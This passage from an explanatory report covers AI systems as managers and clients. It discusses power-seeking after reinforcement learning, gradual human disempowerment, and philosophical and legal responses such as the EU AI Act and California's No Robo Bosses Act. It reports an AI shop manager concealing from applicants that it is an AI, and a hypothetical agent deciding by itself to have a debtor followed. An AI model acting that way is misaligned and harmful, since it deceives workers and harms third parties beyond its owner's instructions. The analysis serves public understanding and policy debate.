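The final version therefore gave such answers less than half as often as the version that had only learned from examples. Preliminary results for a larger model also showed a fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. But a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak, so the height of the peak is doubtful. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding, where a model has little use for extra resources. Training an agent to make money over several months might have a different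 effect. The test also measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do.

These results are evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. But they can't show how a far more capable system would behave if it could win, which is the situation the argument is about.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any AI system turning against them. Disempowerment means losing the ability to understand one's situation, judge by one's own values and influence what happens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that this could happen to humanity as a whole through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI.

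According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with their interests both deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because these systems need them. An employer who needs skilled workers has a reason to want good schools, and a government that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. If AI takes over the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. They also lose much of their deliberate influence, since a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the workers.

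Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, so companies mostly produce what people want. If AI systems did the work and made more of the spending decisions, companies would gradually shift production to meet other demands. Competition could force even reluctant owners to go along, as in the earlier example of the two shops.

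Governments would need people less too. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated security forces could replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. The law might become too complex for citizens to use without an AI system to interpret it.

Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems wrote, chose and spread most of what people read, a harmful idea could survive without benefiting any human.

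Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from AI can lobby governments and shape public opinion. Attempts to fix one problem may also make another worse. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would replace lost wages, but it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy, or absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making each system obedient, or even kind to its own user, would not be enough to prevent it.

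### The comparison with oil-rich states

Some governments already depend much less than others on their citizens' work. Rentier states get most of their revenue from a source such as oil, so they can tax citizens less and pay the army and powerful families to stay loyal. Citizens who pay little tax have less leverage when they demand a say in public spending. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to become less responsive to its citizens in the same way.

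Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also use the comparison, but say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public services and jobs for citizens. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens can live well with little say in how they are governed.

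Oil alone does not determine whether a country is democratic, however. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, so a heavily automated state could become more independent of its citizens than any oil state has been. But being needed does not guarantee political influence, since the Gulf states rely heavily on foreign workers who cannot vote there.

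Irwin and colleagues recommend research into a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models based on the number of tokens, or units of text, they process. At 10 per cent, a provider would pay 10 cents on each dollar of usage it billed. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to act early, while governments still have reasons to care.

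The tax would fall on final consumers, not on sales between businesses, so it would give the government some interest in people being able to afford AI services. But if people's money came mostly from the government, the tax would only recover part of what the government had paid out. The tax could therefore replace lost revenue without making the state depend on its citizens again.

### Whether people would let it happen

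In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out much of what people do when technology threatens them. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. Their account treats society as a nearly passive audience and never explains in detail how AI would overcome organised opposition.

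Workers have often opposed new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He adds that people respond to what they believe is coming, so fear of advanced AI could change its development before it arrives. He calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity".

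Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's ruling party tightly controls companies and public debate. The same technology could therefore lead to different outcomes in different places.

The criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues deal with revolt mainly by suggesting that automated security forces could prevent it. But resistance can also fail. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and people would lose that kind of leverage.

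Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, when people may have little reason to resist. If wages collapse only near the end of automation, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers would have the most bargaining power while they were still doing well.

Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual path for years before unrest interrupted them, and he does not present his account as a predictive model. Kulveit and colleagues do not say how far human involvement could fall before the loss of influence became irreversible, but they suggest things to measure, such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If these figures rose as quickly in countries with strong unions and strict AI laws as elsewhere, that would be evidence against Jedlička's view that institutions can change the outcome. If the figures levelled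 off in those countries and their economies kept pace with others, it would be harder to argue that competition leaves people no choice.

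## What is wrong with being used by a machine

People often agree to be used by one another. A plumber uses her customers to earn a living while they use her to fix leaks, and she may like the job because people need her. If it is acceptable for her to work for a supermarket run by a person, it is not obvious why she should object to working for one run by an AI system. An objection that applies equally to both is an objection to employment in general, so a specific objection to being used by a machine must depend on what changes when a machine is in charge.

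### Merely as a means

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argues that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. A plumber's customers use her as a means, but not merely as a means, because they also ask her price and let her refuse. Kant's example of breaking the rule is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. The lender can't agree to being deceived, because the trick works only if he doesn't know about it.

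One way to apply the rule is therefore to ask whether the person could still agree if she knew what was going on. Luna, the AI shop manager, did not tell some applicants that it was an AI, so they had no chance to agree to the job as it really was. The person who walked in circles in Porto for €9 is a less clear case, because he knew the client hadn't given a reason and took the money anyway.

It is also unclear whether a machine can break Kant's rule at all, because the rule binds only beings who can understand a moral reason and act on it. An AI system that isn't a moral agent doesn't treat people as means, just as a river doesn't when it drowns a farmer's sheep. Its owners, however, are moral agents. An owner who tells a system to cut costs and never asks how it treats the staff uses them merely as means, much as if he had hired a brutal foreman and ignored what the foreman did.

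It is harder to judge an owner who took reasonable care but whose system deceived workers in a way nobody had foreseen. Perhaps nobody has broken Kant's rule in that case, although the workers have still lost what it protects. If the owner finds out and lets the deception continue, he can no longer plead ignorance. The rule is therefore more useful against owners who know what their machines do than in cases where nobody knows.

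### Unfair terms

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone who accepts bad terms because they lack alternatives. The victim may consent to the deal and even gain from it. A driver whose car has broken down in a desert is better off paying $2,000 for a $100 tow than staying there, but the tow-truck operator has still exploited him.

Terms can be unfair whether a person or a program sets them. A machine may add knowledge of how badly each worker needs the money. Suppose a company needs two parcels delivered, and each delivery is worth $20 to it. One courier would refuse anything below $14, while another, whose rent is due tomorrow, would accept $8. A manager who can't tell them apart has to offer both $14 to be sure both parcels get delivered. A system that has learned from the couriers' hours and past refusals can offer one $14 and the other $8. The company then saves $6 at the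 expense of the courier who needs it more, and neither courier sees the other's offer.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes exploitation and domination as ways a stronger party gets a weaker one to choose what the stronger party wants. Exploitation is usually for material benefit, but domination can serve any purpose, such as spreading a political ideology through misinformation. Domination also turns the weaker person into an instrument. A company that stopped exploiting its workers by paying them properly could therefore still dominate them.

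### Power that nobody can contest

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes the usual definition of domination, which comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices that the other is in a position to make, even if it never does interfere. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves her alone. She lives as she likes only because he allows it, and she will probably take care not to annoy him. Interference is also not always wrong. Pettit remarks that an alcoholic may thank someone for locking up the drink.

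By this standard, a kind AI ruler has the same fault as a kind master. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent system with limited powers of government would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions, however well it treated them. People normally deal with domination by reforming the institution responsible. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, for example, and they know enough to judge how well it has done. If the domination comes from the knowledge gap itself, a formal power to overrule the system won't help people who can't tell when to use it.

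Better tools might let people read a system's reasoning, but Rost adds that some of it might be beyond any human's understanding, even with full access. By contrast, a diligent reader could in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even if it was difficult.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automation can make people freer. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has power over everyone he meets, even if citizens approved the law democratically. A program that applies fixed rules has no will to impose, and nobody needs to flatter it. It therefore helps people pass Pettit's eyeball test of whether they can look others in the eye without fear or deference.

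Sparks and Jayaram accept that a program can also pass on the will of its owners. If a bank designs a lending program to suit its own interests and customers can't challenge the results, the program does not make customers freer. Hamilton finds the two positions compatible because both require a way to hold the people behind the system to account. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) argues that some of the algorithms used in ride-hailing and food delivery do create new relationships of domination.

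The case for automation fits a speed camera better than it fits an AI agent like Luna. Luna offered more money to applicants who asked for it, and GPT-4o did not always decide the same dismissal case the same way. An employee whose job depends on such a system has reason to word her messages carefully, as she would with a moody boss. A language model brings back the discretion that Sparks and Jayaram hoped automation would remove, whether or not it has a will.

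### Dignity

Dignity is the worth that people have whether or not they are useful. Pope Leo XIV made it the theme of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. In an October address at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he quoted a passage from the encyclical saying that AI systems have no body, do not go through joy and pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean.

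The Pope warned that putting someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database risks reducing the person to a piece of data. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He also called for institutions that let people examine and question decisions about how AI is developed and used, and obtain a remedy for harm.

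Officials with paper files reduced people to data long before computers. But a clerk may notice that the person at the desk is frightened, and knows what fear is like, which the Pope says a machine can't. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because many clerks never notice. The Pope's strictest rule concerns life, freedom and force, so it does not clearly apply to a shift rota.

The Pope thinks the decisive question about AI is "What purpose should it serve?", according to the English text in Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*. An organisation in which people run errands for an AI system seems to have people serving the AI instead of the AI serving people. But if the errands benefit customers or a human owner, people are still serving other people through a machine. The objection is stronger if the organisation's purpose no longer has anything to do with people.

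### Renting a person

Unease about hiring people as if they were things is much older than AI. JURIST's commentary on RentAHuman says that classical Islamic law treated hiring a person as a form of *ijara*, or lease, the same kind of contract used for a house or an animal. Some scholars in that tradition have objected that this makes labour a thing to lease instead of treating the worker as a party with rights. They regard it as a remnant of the age of slavery.

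American labour activists reached a similar view independently. In 1848 the *Voice of Industry*, a labour newspaper, wrote that someone who sells a product keeps her person, but "when you sell your labor, you sell yourself". The owner of a chair can rent it out and stay at home, but a worker has to go wherever her labour goes and take orders while she is there.

This objection applies to all wage labour, so putting a machine in charge does not obviously make the problem worse. But JURIST notes that the same idea influenced Abraham Lincoln, who argued against wage work as a permanent condition. Someone who expects to become a supervisor, or to save enough to open her own shop, can see taking orders as temporary. If AI systems do all the managing, fewer workers can expect to stop taking orders.

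### A fairer manager that gives no reasons

Suppose Nadia works in a parcel depot. Her last manager gave his friends the good shifts and shouted at everyone else. The company has replaced him with an AI system that divides weekend work equally and pays her $32 an hour, while similar jobs nearby pay $28. But one Monday the system moves her to the night shift. It never gives reasons for its decisions, and nobody at the company will hear an appeal.

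Nadia can't complain of exploitation, since she earns more than she could elsewhere. Kant's rule gives her only a weak complaint, because she knew how the company managed its staff when she took the job, and the equal rota suggests that somebody had the staff's interests in mind. But she can't rule out that a particular decision has a purpose she would reject, such as making her resign. The objection to renting people applies much as it did under the old manager, except that she may no longer have a supervisor's job to aim for.

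The objection from domination still applies, because the company could change the system's settings tomorrow without telling her. She depends on the company to keep the system fair. Her old manager was worse, but she could at least complain to his boss. The company's power over her depends partly on how easily she can leave. While the $28 jobs exist, leaving costs her $4 an hour. If every depot in town used the same system on the same terms, she would have nowhere better to go, and her position would be closer to that of Rost's citizens.

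The objection from dignity survives in part. Nadia can't put her daughter to bed when she works nights, and even if the decision was fair, she may want to hear it from someone who understands what missing bedtime means to her. Not every worker wants this. Shaf Hussain, a food courier in London, told Green European Journal that gig work offers "zero rights and zero protection", but also that he liked not having a human boss. *Dependence and non-intervention* (Oppegaard, 2026) is based on extensive fieldwork among taxi drivers in Oslo who work through platforms. The platforms' management was opaque, unpredictable and non-negotiable, but the drivers stressed their flexibility and did not necessarily experience the management as control. This counts against the claim that everyone finds it degrading to work for a machine, but it doesn't refute the charge of domination, since a kind master's slave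 might also be content.

Giving Nadia reasons and a right of appeal would meet most of what remains. Human reviewers can make a fair system less fair by spoiling good decisions, but this is less likely when they review only appeals. In the earlier example of a program that was right 98 per cent of the time, a doctor who reviewed all 1,000 cases corrected 8 errors and spoiled about 29 correct answers. Suppose Nadia's system is equally accurate, and workers appeal against 15 of the 20 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and 45 of the correct ones. A reviewer as good as that doctor would then correct 6 errors and spoil only one or two correct decisions. Appeals work better because workers often know when a decision about them is wrong, so a much higher share of the cases reviewed are errors. Contested cases may be harder to judge than average, but the reviewer would have to do much worse than the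 doctor before appeals did more harm than good.

### Whether a well-advised life is one's own

Kant also objected to letting others do one's thinking. That objection applies even to people who only take a machine's advice, though they may seem to have less to complain about because they can ignore it. In a 1784 essay on enlightenment, he criticised people who rely on a book to understand for them, a pastor to be their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet, three roles that an AI assistant can fill.

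Suppose Tom follows an assistant's advice for twenty years on what to study, where to live and whom to marry, and its judgement is always better than his would have been. His life goes well, but one may wonder how far he is leading his own life.

A common reply is that governing one's own life does not require doing all one's own thinking. Tom chose the assistant, had reasons to think it reliable and could have ignored it. Linda Zagzebski, who defends the pre-emption view, argues that a person who reflects conscientiously on her own limits will conclude that she should sometimes believe on authority, so she uses her own judgement when she defers. Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports a similar reply. As Rost summarises it, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. If Tom wants to live by the sea and the assistant finds him a coastal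 town he can afford, it has helped him carry out his own plan.

Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference disempowering in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. They worry when an assistant replaces a person's values with its own, even good ones, because they think people have to discover for themselves what matters to them. In the extreme case, they warn, people could become mere "substrates" through which AI lives.

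On this view, Tom may leave the means to the assistant as long as he chooses the ends. But over twenty years the two are hard to separate, because his marriage and his town will change what he cares about. At 45 he may sincerely say he is glad he took the advice, but the advice helped form the tastes by which he now judges it. Rost has the same worry about government, where a system far more capable than its overseers could influence the measures they use to assess it.

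An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could push them all in the same direction for life. Parents also shape their children's tastes, and people still regard the children's lives as their own. But parents differ from one another, and most expect their children to stop obeying them eventually.

Whether Tom could still refuse the advice probably matters more than how often he accepts it. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of assuming that someone who knows better therefore has a right to rule. The assistant may be right that Tom would be happier as an accountant, but he is still entitled to become a mediocre painter, at least if his choice doesn't burden anyone else. But if he has never refused the advice, he has little evidence that he still can. He could find out by settling some questions without the assistant, and by writing down what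 he wants before he consults it on the rest.

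## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

An AI system can deceive or injure someone even when its owner has taken every reasonable precaution. The victim will want somebody to explain what happened or pay for the damage, and perhaps to face punishment. But it may be that nobody had enough control over the system to deserve the blame, or the blame may fall on a person who had little control but was closest to the accident.

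### Harm that nobody foresaw

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to act differently. With ordinary products, this principle usually identifies who is responsible. If a man burns his house down with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

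Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adjusts to the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The building's manager gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so no engineer could have predicted what it would do that day. The lift wasn't defective in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and calls this a responsibility gap. Society can either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

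The gap looks smaller if one considers the decision to sell the lift as well as its behaviour on one day. The manufacturer could foresee that a lift of this kind would sometimes strand people, even if it couldn't foresee that a particular executive would miss a particular meeting. It could have programmed a maximum wait of five minutes. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

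That still leaves harm of a kind nobody imagined, and harm from risks that were worth taking. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm suffers, even if the designers chose correctly. Insurance or taxes can compensate her without blaming anyone. If a program causes one loss of $50,000 in every 100,000 cases, a charge of 50 cents a case covers it. But she can be compensated without learning what happened. Santoni de Sio (2021) treats having no one to blame and having no one who can account for what happened as separate gaps.

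### Blame for the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. The controls gave no physical sign that one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew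 about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still concentrated on the pilots.

The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish doesn't claim otherwise. She argues that pilots kept the responsibility after control had shifted to automation. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying.

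People can be very quick to blame the operator when an automated system fails. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

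Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident.

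An organisation can easily close a responsibility gap by creating a crumple zone. If nobody answers for a program's prescriptions, a hospital can have a doctor sign them all. She will then be answerable for a wrong prescription, even if she had only ninety seconds to read it.

### Oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to make human oversight a legal duty. It covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias,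 which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that named a cognitive bias. They object that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias falls on the provider, although many of its causes lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how long each doctor has per case. Deployers do have to assign competent people to oversee the system. The duty to raise awareness is also hard to enforce, because showing that an overseer relied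 too much on a machine usually requires knowing what the right answer was.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Mondaq reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, is 2 December 2027. The new date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

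Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary or the person explicitly consents. In those cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise automated decisions, with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

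*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares the two articles. Article 22's wording appears to require only that a person take part in the decision, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight. Someone who watches a system and can really stop it may therefore protect people better than someone who clicks "approve" on every case.

### Whether overseers can do the job

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Green found that most of the evidence suggested they can't. The promise of oversight also makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt, because officials can point to the human in charge and vendors can blame that person if it fails. A rule against "solely" automated decisions gives agencies a reason to add a person who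 approves everything.

Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

One reply is that whether oversight works depends on the conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on their decisions, and suitable intentions. By this standard, the crew of Flight 447 were poor overseers even though they had suitable intentions and some power over the plane, because their instruments misled them and they were probably panicking.

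Courts can also treat a decision as automated when a human was only nominally involved. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so for some of Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said staff had been involved, but the court found their part in those decisions little more than symbolic. The litigation took years, however, and most people who lose an account will not sue.

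A regulator could check in advance whether oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to do this. An auditor can go through a checklist, which takes little effort but might record only that a stop button exists. Researchers can also test whether overseers catch errors, which takes expertise and depends on the setting. Planting wrong recommendations among real ones, as suggested earlier for the Utah pilots, would be a test of the second kind. Article 14 doesn't specify what catch rate is good enough, so someone would still have to decide.

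Green's criticism is strongest where the machine is much more accurate than the reviewer, because the medical studies described earlier found that review could make results worse in such cases. The replies don't remove that problem, but they support his main proposal that the organisation should have to prove its reviewers add something.

### When AI is the manager

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons for the decision, and if the worker asks for a review, it must answer within two weeks. It may not process data about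 her emotional state or private conversations. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This makes them less likely to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

Trade unions supported the directive and platform companies lobbied against it. It passed in 2024 only after Estonia and Greece dropped their opposition, with France and Germany still withholding support. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Workers in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce it against a private company. The directive doesn't cover ordinary employers, so it doesn't protect the baristas who work for Mona in Stockholm. They can already use the GDPR, and Mona would probably count as a high-risk system from December 2027.

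California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) bars ordinary employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state had such a ban.

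An employer may still rely primarily on the system if a person corroborates its output. That person must use other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The employer must then tell the worker that it primarily used AI, name a human contact and, on request, describe the worker's data that the system used. Tobey and colleagues note that the act also forbids employers from using a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against those workers.

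The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the bill with the Teamsters union. It passed the state Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to the office of its author, Sen. McNerney. The California Hospital Association opposed it as part of a coalition, according to the association's *Bill Tracker*. In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring and promotion. He objected that it would have made businesses send notices about even the most harmless tools, HR Dive reported.

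The requirement for outside information is the most useful part of the act. As the X-ray example showed, a reviewer can improve on a more accurate machine if she knows something it doesn't. But where AI does most of the managing, the information may not be independent. At Andon Market, Luna wrote the handbook and recorded the late arrivals, so a reviewer who checked Luna's recommendation against the personnel file would partly be checking it against Luna's own records. A statement from a colleague who had waited outside the locked shop would be better evidence. The word "primarily" also weakens the act, because an employer can call the machine's score one factor among many, and a dismissed worker would find it hard to prove otherwise.

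### When AI is the client

Staff at Andon Market know that Andon Labs is their legal employer, but someone who takes an errand from an AI agent may not know whom she is working for. JURIST's commentary points out that an agent has no legal identity, so it can't be a party to the contract, and that the site obscures who the other party is by saying that agents "hire" people.

Existing law already assigns some responsibility for what software agents do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Courts would probably treat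 whoever set an agent to work as the client. That person can be hard to find, because an agent can register on RentAHuman with only a name and an email address. Money held in escrow may cover the worker's $35 fee, but not her medical bills if she is injured on the job.

Whether someone is an employee depends largely on how much the company controls their work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled so much of what they did. JURIST reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment.

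That argument suits a worker like Nadia better than someone on a single errand. A customer can specify every detail of a wedding cake without becoming the baker's employer. People on RentAHuman advertise their own rates and can ignore every listing, so most of them would probably count as independent contractors. The case for employee status would be stronger for someone who took instructions from the same agent all day, every day, at a rate the agent set.

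Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. Suppose a man has an AI agent track a woman by hiring people for the kind of harmless-looking errands described earlier. If he means to stalk her, he falls under the familiar rule that a person who uses innocent people to commit a crime is generally guilty of it himself. The workers lack the knowledge that most crimes require. Proving the man's intent may be difficult, but the agent's instructions and payment records would help.

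Now suppose a debt collector tells the agent only to "recover what customers owe", and the agent decides by itself to have a debtor followed. The debt collector never wrote, read or expected the instruction to follow the debtor. Criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and JURIST argues that in such a case nobody may have had any of these. This is an example of Matthias's gap in which a person is harmed. A court might still find the debt collector negligent for giving an agent such a broad goal with no limits, and the case against him would be much stronger if he had ignored an earlier warning.

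### A company without people

The party that set an AI agent to work is easiest to hold responsible if it is a person, or a company with people in it. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually loses all its people. As JURIST recounts it, the company replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers, and finally buys back its own shares, so that it has no owners. Customers would hardly notice, and the company's legal status would barely change. Dan-Cohen thought nothing in corporate law prevented this.

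Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. But a director could sign whatever the company's software proposed, so that the company used her for little more than her legal standing. If the company then broke the law, she would be an obvious person to blame. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a limited liability company could operate without even such a director if its only member signed an agreement giving control to software and then left. According to JURIST, Dan-Cohen's lesson is that the law should look at where control really lies rather than at the paperwork.

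One proposal is to recognise the AI system as a legal person. Companies are already legal persons, so this wouldn't require anyone to believe that the system has feelings. It could own property, carry insurance and be sued, which would give victims someone to claim against when no human can be held responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering such a status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it.

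The main objection is that an AI system has only the money it is given. An owner could keep the profits while a poorly funded system took the risks, leaving its victims to sue an entity with $100 in the bank. Shell companies already allow something similar, though courts can sometimes hold their owners liable. Some evidence also suggests that treating software as a colleague makes people feel less responsible for it. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,200 managers checked identical documents. Some believed the documents came from an AI tool, and others believed they came from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3. At companies that already list AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who believed ALEX-3 was the author found 16 per cent fewer errors and were more likely to pass the work to someone else for checking.

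Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law lists AI alongside plants and bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. These laws keep an owner from shifting legal responsibility to the machine. They do little about Dan-Cohen's company, which is already a legal person and needs no new status for its software.

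### Which remedy suits which failure

The main proposals deal with different failures, and most of them leave another one untouched.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A named human employer | The worker can't find anyone who owes her wages or safe conditions | The person named may have no real control |
| Disclosure | People agree to work without knowing that AI is in charge, or what the work is for | It doesn't help those who have no other job to take |
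| A right to contest | A wrong decision about someone stands | People can't contest decisions they never learn about |
| Developer liability | Nobody pays for harm that the user couldn't foresee or prevent | The victim may still get no explanation |
| Limits on delegation | No person takes responsibility for a grave decision | A person may approve whatever the machine recommends |

Developer liability is the remedy most relevant to Matthias's gap, because it can make someone pay without proof of fault. The SAFE AI Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026, and courts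 may consider a product's ability to keep learning. It compensates people for injury and damaged property, which would help a child hurt by a robot, but not for purely financial losses like those of the executive stuck on the 34th floor.

Whether the developer or the user should pay depends partly on who can prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same AI manager, and a fault sometimes makes it schedule staff for illegal hours. The developer could fix the fault for $50,000. Guarding against it separately would cost each shop $200, or $200,000 in total. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to make the cheaper fix. But if one owner tells the AI manager to ignore the limits on working hours, he is best placed to prevent the harm, and a law that made only the developer liable would not hold him responsible.

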